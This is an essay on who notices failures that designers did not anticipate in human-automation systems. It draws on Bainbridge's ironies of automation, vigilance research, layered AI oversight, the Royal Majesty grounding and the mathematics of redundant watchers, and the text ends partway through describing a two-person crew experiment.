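# Who should notice failures that designers did not anticipate when people and automated monitors work together

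## Why people are left to watch for what designers did not foresee

Automated systems run chemical plants, steer ships, fly aircraft and read medical scans, and their designers know that they will sometimes fail. Designers fit a sensor, set an alarm or write a procedure for the failures they can foresee, but someone still has to detect the ones they did not. Deciding who should do this is an old problem in human factors, the study of how people work with machines.

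Three parties could notice a failure that designers did not anticipate. An operator runs or supervises the system while it works and can intervene. An automated monitor is a device or program that watches another system and raises an alarm, or acts, when it detects a fault. The organisation is the company, agency or department that buys the equipment, writes the rules and decides who looks at what.

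*A Review of Human-Automation Interaction Failures and Lessons Learned* (Sheridan and Nadler, 2006) describes how a failure got past such arrangements at a batch chemical reactor in England. One computer controlled the flow of catalyst to the reactor and of cooling water to the condenser that removed the heat, and it also served as the automated monitor. Its programmers had been told to make it sound an alarm and leave all the controls as they were if any fault occurred in the plant. One day a sensor signalled low oil in a gearbox, so the computer sounded the alarm and froze the controls. By coincidence, catalyst had just been added to the reactor and the computer had only begun to increase the cooling water, so the water flow stayed low. The reactor overheated, the relief valve lifted and the contents escaped into the atmosphere.

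Every component, including the software, worked as specified. Holding everything constant is sensible when a plant is in a steady state but dangerous during a reaction. The alarm was little help because an operator who heard it would probably have thought about the gearbox first.

Sheridan and Nadler use the case to argue that automation changes the human job without eliminating it. Hands-on control is replaced by supervisory control, in which a person plans the action, teaches (programs) the computer, monitors what it does, intervenes if it fails or meets something it cannot handle, and learns from the experience. Different people often do these tasks. Programmers finish their work long before the shift begins, and the operator then monitors a machine that someone else programmed.

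### What counts as an unanticipated failure

An unanticipated failure here means one for which the designers provided no working detector, alarm or procedure, whether or not they could have foreseen it. This includes a fault they did foresee if its alarm is broken. The definition does not assign blame.

Sometimes nobody imagined the cause of a failure. On Qantas flight 72, the aircraft's electronics sent some data under the wrong label, which corrupted the readings of the angle at which the wing met the air. The system checked such data, but the errors were brief enough to get past the check (van Paassen, Landman and colleagues, 2024, *Framing Automation and Human Error*).

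In other cases, such as the English reactor, the designers understand each part but nobody has tested the combination. Skraaning and Jamieson call a related group "systemic automation failures": the automation does what its designers intended, but another part of the system has failed and feeds it bad data. In *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, Cooke accepts the label but wants to go further. Most automation now works alongside many other machines and people, so in her view it makes more sense to study how the whole system responds than how one operator responds to one broken device.

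Other failures produce a signal that nobody is assigned to read. Sheridan and Nadler recount how American forces shot down their own Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq. A surveillance officer believed she was responsible for identifying and tracking aircraft only up to the 36th parallel. The controller responsible for the area north of that line believed the surveillance officer was covering it too, and took no action. Similarly, before a Milstar satellite was lost, nobody tested the launch software with the actual data tape because every tester assumed someone else was doing it. At one steelworks, a signal that told transport workers the state of the blast furnace stayed broken because two departments were each waiting for the other to repair it.

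An organisation can assign someone to read a signal that is going unread. This remedy does not work for a cause of failure that nobody has imagined, because nobody knows which signal that person should read.

### Bainbridge's argument

The classic account of why this work falls to the operator is *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London. The paper is mainly about process plants, with some examples from the flight deck.

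She begins with the designer who thinks of the operator as unreliable and so automates as much as possible, leaving the operator "the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate". These tasks are an arbitrary collection that nobody planned as a job. They include unanticipated failures almost by definition, since a designer cannot automate the response to a failure they have not thought of.

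The job left to operators is to watch the automation and take over when it goes wrong. Taking over requires manual skill and a working knowledge of the process, both of which fade without use. Operators also need to know what the plant is currently doing. Bainbridge notes that operators of manual plants would come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who gets involved only when an alarm sounds doesn't know the current state of the plant and has no time to learn it.

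Bainbridge draws on laboratory research on vigilance, or sustained attention to a source that seldom shows anything important. She writes that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention to such a source for more than about half an hour. An automatic alarm with a sound must therefore monitor for unlikely abnormalities.

But alarms fail too, and someone has to notice when they do. That job naturally falls to the operator. But the alarm was installed because the operator could not keep watching a source of information where little happens, and the operator will check the equipment even less if it has worked well for a long time. One traditional way to make operators pay attention is to have them keep a log, but Bainbridge observes that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

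Bainbridge finally argues that the operator cannot check in real time whether the computer is following its rules correctly, because the plant uses a computer to decide faster, weigh more variables and apply more exact criteria than a person can. The operator can only judge at a higher level whether its decisions look acceptable. But if the company installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear on what grounds the operator should overrule it. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task".

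This last step proves less than it seems to about unanticipated failures. An operator can see that a reactor is getting too hot without recomputing the valve settings. Noticing such a failure requires judging whether the results are acceptable, which operators can do if they still know what acceptable results look like. Her argument therefore depends more on her claims about fading knowledge and attention.

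### Vigilance and complacency

The research on attention goes back to 1943, when the psychologist Norman Mackworth investigated why British airborne radar operators were missing German submarines, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. *Performance-linked visual feedback slows response times during a sustained attention task* outlines his test, in which a pointer moves round a blank clock face in short, equal steps for two hours and the participant responds whenever it takes a double-length step.

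*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reports that Mackworth found a robust decline in detections after the first half hour. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, while urging people to pay special attention had no effect. So "impossible" is too strong. People get worse at watching, at a rate that depends on how the organisation arranges the work. Bainbridge's conclusion still holds, because even a moderate decline makes it unwise to rely on people to catch a rare and dangerous event.

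Psychologists still disagree about what declines in people who keep watch. Watchers may become less able to tell a target from the background, become more reluctant to report a doubtful one, or stop looking for a while. Klein and Feltmate expect no single explanation to cover every case. They describe an experiment in which the share of trials with a target varied between 2% and 36%. When targets were rarer, people reported a smaller share of them and raised fewer false alarms.

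These experiments probably overestimate how well people notice unanticipated failures. Participants know what a target looks like and that some will appear, but an operator watching for an unanticipated failure doesn't know what it will look like or whether one will occur.

Complacency, a different weakness, means checking an automated system less than its risks call for because it has been reliable so far. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found that it arises when people have several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automation for their attention. Sheridan and Nadler report an example from 2001, in which air traffic controllers watched a radar display with the help of a program that predicted conflicts between aircraft. The program was highly reliable and helped controllers call out conflicts faster. In one scenario it gave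 no warning because it had no access to a pilot's intention to change course. Controllers found that conflict late or missed it, and eye tracking showed that those who missed it had looked at the radar less than when they worked the same scenario without the program.

Laziness does not explain all of this inattention. As Sheridan and Nadler point out, people gain nothing by watching very reliable automation when little is at stake, so most people don't monitor their home heating system. The same habit becomes complacency when missing a failure could have serious consequences.

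### Remedies and their limits

One of Bainbridge's remedies was to give operators artificial help, "if necessary even alarms on alarms", when they must notice an improbable event quickly. She recognized the practical problem that a mass of flashing red lights confuses people. A deeper problem is that an alarm that monitors another alarm covers only the faults its own designer thought of.

People can also misunderstand an alarm that works. *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* (Strauch, 2017), a reassessment of Bainbridge by a retired US National Transportation Safety Board investigator, describes an oil pipeline that ruptured near Marshall, Michigan, in 2010. Alarms sounded almost at once in the control centre in Edmonton, Canada, but the operators and the supervisors they called in thought the cause was a harmless break in the flow inside the pipe. The operators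 twice ran the pumps to close the supposed gap, which drove more oil out through the rupture. The detection delay, meaning the time between the start of a failure and the moment someone able to act recognises it, was more than 17 hours. By the time an employee at the site told the operators what had happened, over 800,000 gallons had spilled.

Another remedy is to build systems that fail obviously. Automatic control can camouflage a fault by compensating for it until it can no longer do so. This happened on a China Airlines Boeing 747 in February 1985, near the end of a long flight from Taipei to San Francisco. One engine lost power, and the autopilot steered against the uneven thrust with larger and larger corrections. The crew, busy with the engine, missed the few signs of how large the corrections had become. The autopilot reached its limit, and the aircraft fell from 41,000 feet to 9,500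 before the pilots regained control. Bainbridge proposes that automatic controls also monitor for unusual movement in the variables they control. That would catch many faults that designers did not foresee, but only if the faults disturb a variable they chose to monitor.

Bainbridge also recommended training operators in general strategies. No simulator can present an unknown fault, but trainers can give operators practice in solving problems with the information they have. She thought it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then put them in the system "to provide intelligence". Strauch is less hopeful about simulators. The pipeline operators had simulator training, but it had become routine and did not prepare them for the rupture. Companies also have little financial reason to train operators beyond what regulators require, although Bainbridge's argument implies that operators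 of the most reliable systems need the most training because they get the least practice.

She argued that some failures should not be left to people. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the system should do so automatically. If a failure unfolds within seconds, the response must be automatic and reliable. If engineers cannot provide such a response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant.

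Strauch concludes that the ironies are still unresolved and will probably remain so. Regulators and the public will want a person present as long as no developer can credibly promise a system free of anomalies. He finds the same lapse in airline accidents at New York in 1984, Amsterdam in 2009 and San Francisco in 2013. The pilots left the speed to the autothrottle, which controls engine power, and did not notice that the speed was wrong. The lapse recurred even though investigators had published their findings on the earlier accidents.

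Accident reports may make human monitoring look less successful than it is. They seldom include the failures that operators caught, so they cannot show how often people succeed. Strauch also stresses that accidents have become rarer. The United States had two or three major airline accidents a year around 1983, but when he wrote, the most recent fatal one involving a jet was the 2013 crash. He credits better equipment, procedures, oversight and training, particularly devices that warn pilots of terrain, bad weather and other aircraft. Those devices detect dangers already familiar from earlier crashes, so the improvement is better evidence about anticipated failures than about unanticipated ones.

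### The case for a human watcher

People have much against them as monitors, but Van Paassen and colleagues argue that operators are still needed, at least for cases in which designers misjudge the context. A lift's designers can list most of what will happen to it because it works in a nearly closed world, with a clear shaft and a fixed number of floors. Designers have no such list for street traffic, which is an open environment.

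They illustrate what a person could add with two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in which an automatic system acted on a faulty sensor. The sensor's signal indicated a stall, a loss of lift, from the start of each flight, while the aircraft accelerated and climbed normally. No rule in the system compared the signal with the aircraft's motion. A person who knew how aircraft fly and was watching the signal would have concluded that the sensor was broken. This observer is hypothetical, and the pilots' instruments did not show the signal. The example supports the claim that people can recognise what no rule describes, if they can see the evidence. It also assumes that the machine only follows rules, so it carries less weight against an automated monitor that can itself reason about an unfamiliar situation.

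Recognising a fault is also not enough if the watcher defers to the machine. Cooke describes an experiment in which three-member teams took reconnaissance photographs from a simulated remotely piloted aircraft. One member secretly worked for the experimenters, posing as an artificial teammate and making deliberate errors, such as misunderstanding messages. When an ordinary display failed, the two real participants worked around it by passing each other the missing information. When the "artificial" teammate failed, they badgered it to do as they asked, and many teams moved on without the photograph. Some participants said that the fault must be their own, since the artificial intelligence should know the task better than they did.

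### Duty, ability and blame

Arguments about human watchers often confuse three questions that have different answers. The first is who has the duty to notice, that is, which person, machine or organisation was assigned in advance to detect that something is wrong. The second is who is able to notice, which depends on what the watcher can see, knows and has time for. The third is who is held accountable after a failure is missed.

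The captain of the China Airlines flight had the duty to notice the problem, but a tiring flight and an autopilot that hid the problem made this hard for him. Investigators faulted him for not monitoring his instruments properly. Strauch remarks that they did not mention how hard it is to monitor an automated system for hours on end.

Sometimes people notice a problem and report it, but nothing changes. Sheridan and Nadler describe a pump that lets hospital patients dose themselves with painkillers. Nurses had long reported that it was hard to program. In 2000 a healthy woman who had just given birth died after such a pump gave her four times the lethal dose of morphine, and later investigations estimated that programming errors had caused between 65 and 650 deaths. The manufacturer reportedly maintained that the pump had no design flaws, and the litigation focused on the nurse and the hospital.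 The nurses had no one to report to who had both the duty and the power to act.

### Oversight in layers

One response is to divide the job of watching instead of looking for a single watcher. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) sets out a framework for human oversight of AI systems, partly in response to the European Union's AI Act, which requires such oversight for high-risk systems. In this framework, oversight is deliberate, meaning that someone must explicitly assign it and train the people who do it. It also has at least three layers.

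The running example is a hospital that uses AI to look for bleeding in head scans. In the real-time layer, a radiologist checks individual results and corrects errors before they harm the patient. In the systemic layer, a developer or clinical safety officer watches the tool's performance over many cases and has it retrained or restricted if its accuracy declines. In the compliance layer, an officer enforces legal and contractual obligations, for instance by using patients' reports to demand retraining. The layers describe roles, so one radiologist can use the tool, overrule it and report a suspicious pattern to the people responsible for the system.

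Having some people check individual results and others review many results over time can help them notice unanticipated failures. A radiologist who sees one wrong result cannot tell a chance error from a new fault, while someone with a month of results may be able to. But this wider review takes days or weeks, so it mostly prevents later harm, and it still depends on someone deciding which data to collect.

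Gaube and colleagues also describe what overseers need to be able to oversee a system. The relevant information must reach them, and they must pick it out from other information and interpret it correctly. They then need the authority and skill to intervene, and intervention must be feasible in the circumstances. Without these conditions, Gaube and colleagues warn, oversight creates an illusion of control, and the overseers become scapegoats for designers or organisations.

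So far the framework has been tried only on paper, as a template filled in for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, writing down the roles revealed that two people were formally responsible for oversight and that each might leave it to the other. It is useful to find this out before anyone relies on the arrangement, but the exercise did not measure whether organisations that use the template miss fewer failures.

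## The grounding of the Royal Majesty, 1995: an alarm that shared the fault it was meant to catch

The Royal Majesty, a three-year-old cruise ship with 1,509 people on board, ran aground near Nantucket Island, Massachusetts, on the evening of 10 June 1995. The weather was clear, the sea was calm and the officers were well rested. They thought the ship was about 17 nautical miles east of its actual position. Nobody was injured, but repairs and lost revenue cost about $7 million.

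The ship had a working alarm to warn the crew of unreliable position data, but it never sounded. *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, explains why.

### How the ship went off course

The ship left St George's, Bermuda, for Boston just after noon on 9 June. Its integrated bridge system gathered readings from many instruments at a central console, so that one officer could run the ship from there. An autopilot made by the German company STN Atlas Elektronik steered the ship along a programmed track. The crew had set the autopilot to take the ship's position from a Raytheon GPS receiver.

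The cable to the receiver's antenna lay in the open on the roof of the bridge, where people sometimes walked. About 52 minutes after departure, it came far enough out of its connection to cut off the satellite signal. The NTSB could not establish whether someone had tripped over the cable or damaged it during maintenance.

Without a satellite signal, the receiver switched automatically to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position and its course and speed since then. This method ignores sideways drift. The autopilot steered by these estimates, so it did not correct for the wind and sea, which were pushing the ship west-south-west at an average of about half a mile an hour.

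The receiver did signal the change. It chirped for about a second, like a digital watch. Its small screen showed "DR", for dead reckoning, and "SOL", which meant it had no satellite position. It flagged the data it sent to the autopilot as invalid, and it closed a switch that an installer could connect to a louder alarm.

None of this worked as a warning. According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1995), an urgent letter sent to shipping associations two months after the accident, the receiver was behind a wall, about 15 feet from the console. Nobody had connected an alarm to the switch, and the autopilot's software did not read the flag.

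### Why the alarm stayed silent

The autopilot checked the GPS by continuously estimating the ship's position by dead reckoning, using the gyrocompass and speed log, and comparing the estimate with the position the receiver sent. If the two were more than 200 metres apart, a loud alarm sounded at the console. Otherwise, the autopilot accepted the receiver's position and started its next estimate from there.

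This is a reasonable way to catch a receiver that suddenly reports the wrong position. Restarting the estimate from the GPS position was also reasonable, because dead reckoning drifts from the true position even when all the equipment works. At this voyage's average rate of drift, an estimate that was never restarted would have been 200 metres from a correct GPS position after about 13 minutes, and the alarm would have sounded for the rest of the trip to Boston.

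But once the receiver was on dead reckoning, it did the same calculation as the autopilot, using the same gyrocompass and speed log. Both estimates left out the drift, so they continued to agree as the ship moved away from both estimated positions. Another alarm, for straying from the planned track, measured the distance from the track to the receiver's false position, so it stayed silent as well.

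This is a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables several supposedly separate safeguards at once. Bainbridge asked who would notice when an alarm breaks, but this alarm was not broken, and a routine test would probably have found nothing wrong with it. The problem was that it was not independent of the device it monitored. The same problem can arise when one AI model checks another.

The same fault undermined the crew's manual checks. Every hour the officer on watch marked the ship's position on a paper chart, using coordinates copied from the GPS receiver. The radar screen showed an electronic map of the track and its buoys, which the system also positioned by GPS. Because the chart and the map both relied on GPS, their agreement was no evidence that either was right.

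### Why nobody had anticipated it

Both manufacturers had planned for a loss of satellite signals. Raytheon designed its receiver as a stand-alone device in the mid-to-late 1980s, before GPS was fully operational. Falling back on dead reckoning made sense for a navigator who was looking at its screen.

The trouble came from connecting the GPS receiver to an autopilot. The two devices communicated through the industry standard NMEA 0183, in which each device identifies itself with a code, "GP" for a GPS receiver. The standard also let a receiver report which positioning system it was using, but the list of systems did not include dead reckoning. Raytheon therefore kept the GP code in both GPS and dead-reckoning modes and relied on the "invalid" flag to mark dead-reckoning positions.

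STN Atlas's designers assumed that a device with the GP code would send only satellite positions. They expected a receiver that had lost its satellites to send blank fields, stop transmitting or repeat the same position, and the autopilot would have alerted the crew in each case. They did not plan for a position that kept changing plausibly but was flagged as invalid. They had also programmed the autopilot to an earlier version of the standard than the receiver used.

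Majesty Cruise Line, the ship's owner, had configured the receiver to fall back on dead reckoning. STN Atlas said that nobody told it this during construction, only that Loran-C, a land-based radio navigation system, would back up the GPS. Lützhöft and Dekker (2002), in *On Your Watch*, a reconstruction of the accident from the crew's point of view, add that nobody told the installers either.

The NTSB did not think this excused STN Atlas, which claimed compatibility with the standard and could have made the autopilot read the flag. It also concluded that a failure modes and effects analysis would probably have exposed the problem. In such an analysis, engineers work out how each component could fail and how that would affect the whole system. Aerospace companies did this routinely. The failure was therefore foreseeable, but the two companies had each examined only their own product.

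The crew had learned to trust the alarm during an earlier problem. The ship's superstructure used to block the satellite signal for a few minutes at a time, which made the GPS position jump. The alarm usually sounded and the map jerked about on the radar screen, so officers concluded that they would know when the GPS was unreliable. In February 1995 the company moved the antenna to fix this, and Lützhöft and Dekker suggest that the move may be why the cable lay in the open. The new fault caused no sudden jumps like those that had set off the alarm before.

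### The chances to notice

Three officers took turns on the bridge, each working four hours and resting for eight. They stood nine watches between the cable failure and the grounding. They clearly had the duty to notice, because the ship's written procedures made the officer on watch responsible for safe navigation and required him to call the captain if an expected buoy or landmark did not appear.

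The receiver's chirp came about 20 minutes after the harbour pilot had left the ship. Lützhöft and Dekker think the activity of departure could easily have drowned it out. The codes remained on the screen for the rest of the voyage, and officers went to the receiver every hour to copy the coordinates. All of them testified that they had not seen the codes, although they knew what the codes meant.

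A nearby Loran-C receiver showed the ship's correct position after the grounding, and the NTSB found no sign that it had malfunctioned earlier. The second officer did not compare it with the GPS because he thought of it as a backup in case the GPS failed. The chief officer said he did compare them, at 17:00 and 18:00 on the last day, and found their positions about a mile apart. This is hard to reconcile with an error that had reached about 16 miles by 20:42. The NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking the two.

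The chief officer was also on watch when the ship should have passed the "BA" buoy, which marks the entrance to the shipping lanes for Boston. At about 18:45 he saw a radar echo where the map showed the buoy, at about the time he expected it. The echo probably came from a different buoy, which marked a wreck about 17 miles west of the lanes. Glare from the setting sun kept him from identifying it by eye. When the captain telephoned to ask about the "BA" buoy, the chief officer replied that the ship had passed it and that he had detected it on radar. He did not mention that he had not confirmed it by eye, and the captain did not ask.

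The second officer took over at 20:00. He had been on the ship for less than six weeks and had stood watches alone for less than three. He missed several signs in the next two and a half hours:

- At about 20:30 a lookout reported a yellow light, and soon afterwards both lookouts reported high red lights. The red lights were on radio towers on Nantucket, which ships in the Boston lanes cannot normally see. The second officer acknowledged the reports and did nothing. Nobody mentioned the lights to the captain, who came to the bridge shortly afterwards.
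- He had reduced the radar's range from 12 miles to 6, as officers often do near the coast. Nantucket would have appeared on the wider setting.
- He never saw the next buoy, "BB". When the captain asked about it at 21:45 and again at about 22:00, he said that he had seen it. He later explained that he had checked the GPS and was on track, and that "perhaps the radar did not reflect the buoy".
- A few minutes after the captain left at 22:10, a lookout reported blue and white water straight ahead, a sign of shallows. Again the second officer took no action.

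The ship also had a depth sounder, which did not depend on GPS. Its alarm normally sounded when there was less than three metres of water under the keel. In port the crew set it to zero to stop it sounding constantly. Nobody had changed it back, and none of the officers noticed in 34 hours. At the usual setting it might have given 40 minutes' warning. *A WBA of the Royal Majesty Accident* (Husemann, Ladkin and colleagues, 2003) diagrams the causes of the accident and puts the depth alarm on a separate branch from the failed comparison inside the bridge system. The forgotten setting had disabled the alarm, not the cable fault.

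Fishermen were the first people known to have noticed the error. At 20:42, the crew of one fishing boat tried to radio the "cruise boat", and the crew of a second then read out the ship's position. The fishermen agreed among themselves, in Portuguese, that the ship was in the wrong place, and one said he had been watching it on radar for half an hour. Nobody on the Royal Majesty answered. The NTSB thought this reasonable, partly because the position the fishermen gave was about 17 miles from where the second officer believed he was. The error they were trying to report therefore made it easy to assume they meant another ship.

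At about 22:20 the ship suddenly veered. The second officer took manual control without knowing why it had veered. The captain ran to the bridge, switched on another radar at the 12-mile setting and saw Nantucket less than 10 miles away. He ordered a hard turn to the right, but the ship struck the shoal before the helmsman could respond. The fault had gone unnoticed for about 33 and a half hours, and by then the captain had at most a few minutes to act.

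### Why a change of watch brought no fresh check

The watch changed eight times between the cable failure and the grounding. The ship's procedures required each new officer to check the ship's position and the condition of the navigation equipment for himself. In principle, an officer who has not just spent four hours trusting the displayed position is well placed to question it.

Each officer took over the same display and a chart with positions plotted from the same receiver. The rules did not require him to consult anything else. A company circular required officers to check the position at least every 30 minutes, but it did not specify how or require them to compare GPS with Loran-C.

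The handovers also left out reasons for doubt. At 20:00 the two officers discussed traffic, course, speed and position, but the chief officer didn't say how he had identified the buoy. The second officer therefore didn't learn that the position lacked its main visual confirmation. Lützhöft and Dekker point out that the second officer had little reason to question a colleague who had gone to sea for over 20 years and spent 30 of the past 36 months on this ship.

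The captain's visits to the bridge could have provided an outside check. He came often, looked at the chart and the radar map, and left satisfied. He testified that he did not verify the position himself because his officers had reported both buoys and the map showed the ship on track. Lützhöft and Dekker suggest that the officers may have taken his visits as an inspection that the ship had passed. If so, they were reassured partly by the silence of a captain who was himself relying partly on their reports.

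So four men could have noticed the error, but they were not four independent checks. An officer told to work out the position from Loran-C and soundings alone, without seeing the GPS, would have added much more than another officer looking at the same screen.

### Available and observable

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the grounding was the officers' overreliance on the automation, the company's failure to train them in it, faults in the design of the bridge system and its procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on several signs that the ship was off course. It added that international standards were inadequate for training officers and for designing, installing and testing such systems.

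Lützhöft and Dekker object that the NTSB cites research showing that people monitor automation poorly, then faults the officers for missing opportunities. Saying what the officers should have done does not explain why their actions made sense to them at the time. Lützhöft and Dekker also ask why anyone would install a warning system if relying on it is a mistake.

Lützhöft and Dekker's central distinction is between available and observable data. Data are available if someone can show afterwards that they were there to see, and observable if a person doing the job could have understood their meaning at the time. Their test is whether an indication helps people see something they did not expect. The codes "DR" and "SOL" failed this test because they were about one-sixth the size of the coordinates, which looked the same in either mode. An officer could therefore copy the position without noticing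 the codes.

Three officers missed the codes repeatedly over nine watches, so individual carelessness is a poor explanation. The NTSB criticised the tiny codes, the one-second chirp and the receiver's location. It also suggested that officers had learned to ignore the codes because they had seen them so often during the earlier signal problems.

Lützhöft and Dekker are less convincing about Loran-C when they say that it was almost impossible to see what the difference between two sets of coordinates meant without plotting them. At that latitude, 17 miles of westward error is about 22 minutes of longitude, more than a third of a degree. An officer who compared the numbers near the end of the voyage should have seen that something was badly wrong, even if he could not picture where the ship was.

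Their argument is also weak on the last two hours. The lookouts saw and reported the red lights and the discoloured water, so both were observable. Lützhöft and Dekker reply that the second officer was so sure of the ship's position that he did not experience them as warnings, and that saying he had seen the buoy may have meant much the same to him as saying he had reached its position. That may well explain his behaviour, but the statement was still untrue, and it deprived the captain of the one fact that the captain's own procedures said he must have.

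The two accounts partly answer different questions. The second officer's false report matters a great deal if the company is deciding whether to replace him, but the nine watches matter more for predicting whether his replacement would see the codes.

### Who had to watch afterwards

The NTSB issued urgent recommendations in August 1995, asking shipping bodies and manufacturers to warn ship operators and look for other faults that might change an autopilot's behaviour without anyone noticing. It issued a longer set with its final report in April 1997.

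| Recipient | What the NTSB recommended in 1997 |
|---|---|
| Majesty Cruise Line | Train officers formally and repeatedly; have them verify positions with landmarks, soundings and more than one instrument, and report missed buoys; review officers' performance; protect cables |
| US Coast Guard | Check bridge systems, training and position-checking procedures on visiting passenger ships; study how officers monitor automation; propose international standards and independent inspections |
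| STN Atlas | Compare independent position receivers and alert the crew to changes of mode; advise customers to have a final failure analysis of each installation |
| Raytheon | Make receivers identify their mode; make alarms sound until someone silences them |
| National Marine Electronics Association and International Electrotechnical Commission | Revise their standards so that receivers can report dead reckoning; have members report gaps in the standards |
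| International Council of Cruise Lines | Ask members to adopt the training, watchkeeping and cable measures, continuous alarms, comparison of receivers and failure analyses |
| International Chamber of Shipping and the tanker owners' association INTERTANKO | Ask members to adopt continuous alarms, comparison of receivers and failure analyses |

Comparing independent receivers is the most promising of these measures against unanticipated failures. It can reveal an error whose cause nobody predicted, because a loose cable and a software error would both appear as a gap between two positions. But it detects only errors in position, and only if the receivers do not share a fault. A failure analysis can cover more of the ship but finds only the problems analysts think to ask about. In *Safety Recommendation* (1997), a letter to STN Atlas, the NTSB asked for a final analysis of each installation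 because details often vary from ship to ship.

The NTSB left officers primarily responsible for navigation and asked other organisations to check that they had the training, procedures and equipment to navigate. The Coast Guard, for example, was to check on visiting passenger ships that officers used several independent means of finding their position. It was also to propose that an independent authority inspect each integrated bridge when it was installed and periodically throughout the ship's life.

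After the accident, Majesty Cruise Line quickly dealt with this particular fault by fitting a GPS receiver that could not do dead reckoning. The new receiver sent blank fields when it lost the satellites, which should set off the autopilot's alarm at once.

Changing the training rules took much longer. Another cruise ship, the Crown Princess, heeled over sharply in July 2006. The Maritime Executive's *NTSB Issues Five Safety Recommendations* (2008) lists the Coast Guard, the cruise industry's association and two equipment makers among the recipients of new recommendations. In a letter that cited the Royal Majesty, the NTSB (2008) wrote that international rules still did not require officers to train on integrated navigation systems.

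## Experiments on whether two watchers notice more than one

Three watch officers and a captain missed the Royal Majesty's error. The accident cannot show how much each extra man helped, because there was no identical voyage with only one officer. Psychologists can make that comparison in a laboratory by giving the same unreliable machine to people working alone and in pairs, then counting what each group misses.

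Earlier research gave reasons to expect either result. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes experiments in which people did simple tasks better because others were present. It also describes research on social loafing, in which people make less effort on a task when they share responsibility for it. In one 1989 study, people in groups of three thought of 75% as many uses for a common object as they did alone. When the job was to spot brief flashes on a computer screen, the groups made more than twice as many errors.

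### One watcher and one machine

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, measured how well one person catches what an automated monitor misses. Forty people completed four half-hour sessions of a flight simulation, steering and managing fuel by hand while an automated routine looked for system malfunctions. The routine's reliability stayed either high or low for some participants and switched between the two every ten minutes for others.

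After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine caught substantially fewer of its failures than people with the changeable one. But when monitoring was the only task, people caught failures very efficiently, and the routine's reliability made no difference. This suggests that a second person with nothing else to do might be a good watcher, at least for half an hour and for familiar kinds of malfunction.

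Skitka asked whether people would have missed the same events without any automation. Eighty students used a joystick to follow a moving target, and pressed buttons when their aircraft passed a point on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. The gauges and map still showed those six, and the students knew that, unlike the aid, the instruments could not fail.

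Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events that the aid did not catch, while students without it missed 0.18. Over all 100 events, though, the aided students gave more correct responses, about 89 compared with 84. A company that counts only total errors would therefore be right to buy the aid, but its staff would become much worse at catching the events the aid misses.

The students who agreed most strongly that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" also missed more events. This correlation comes from a questionnaire filled in afterwards, so it is weak evidence of a cause, but we would expect it if people treat a machine somewhat as they treat a colleague.

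### The arithmetic of a second watcher

Redundancy means giving the same task to two or more people or devices so that one can catch what another misses. If one watcher misses a failure with probability *p* and another with probability *q*, and their misses are independent, both miss it with probability *pq*. Two such watchers who each miss one failure in ten would both miss one in a hundred. Adding a third, equally reliable and independent watcher would reduce this to one in a thousand.

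Independence, a strong assumption, means that one watcher's miss does not make the other's more likely. If both watchers miss with probability *p*, and *r* is the correlation between their misses, the chance that both miss is *p*² + *rp*(1 − *p*). With *p* at 10%, a correlation of 0.3 raises the joint miss rate from 1% to 3.7%. A correlation of 1 raises it to 10%, so the second watcher adds nothing. The Royal Majesty's receiver and autopilot were close to a correlation of 1 once the antenna cable had come loose.

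Sharing the task may also make each watcher less careful. If each person's miss rate rises from *p* to *p*′ but their misses stay independent, the pair still misses fewer failures than one careful person as long as *p*′² is smaller than *p*. For example, if a person working alone misses 10%, each member of the pair would have to miss about 32% before the pair did worse. Carelessness alone therefore has to be severe to cancel the benefit, but it does more harm when misses are also correlated. If each person's miss rate doubles to 20% and the correlation is 0.3, the pair misses 8.8% of failures, only slightly fewer than the 10% that one careful person misses.

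The best-known warning about lost effort concerns armed guards at nuclear sites. After the attacks of September 2001, experts urged the US Congress to add more guards, but Scott Sagan's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) argued that this could make the sites less secure. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) lists Sagan's three possible reasons as common-mode error, social shirking and overcompensation.

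In Sagan's model of shirking, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each added guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that the collapse of the force in this model depends heavily on subtracting a fixed amount. If each added guard instead multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85 or 0.95, the force never collapses. The table shows all the cases, assuming the guards' failures are otherwise independent.

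| Guards | No loss of effort | Sagan: subtract 15 points | Bunn: multiply by 0.85 | Bunn: multiply by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 94% | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 98% | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | over 99% | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | over 99% | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | over 99% | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Two guards do better than one in every column. Sagan's model is an argument against large groups of watchers, but not against adding a second watcher.

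Bunn thought multiplying more plausible, because people with experience of guarding dangerous sites generally use many guards. He added that a larger force might make each guard more effective. Some guards at American nuclear plants had told interviewers that they would probably run from an attack because they expected to be outgunned, and they might stay if they thought they could win. He also noted that no public data showed how strong any of these effects were. Experiments are needed to measure how much loafing occurs, because the models only show what would follow from a given amount.

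### Crews of two

Skitka's second experiment used the same simulation and kind of automated aid, with 48 people working alone and 48 crews of two. In each crew, one student acted as pilot, steering and pressing the buttons. The experimenters told both students they were responsible for watching the gauges and map. They also gave the second student 75 multiplication problems to imitate a co-pilot's other duties.

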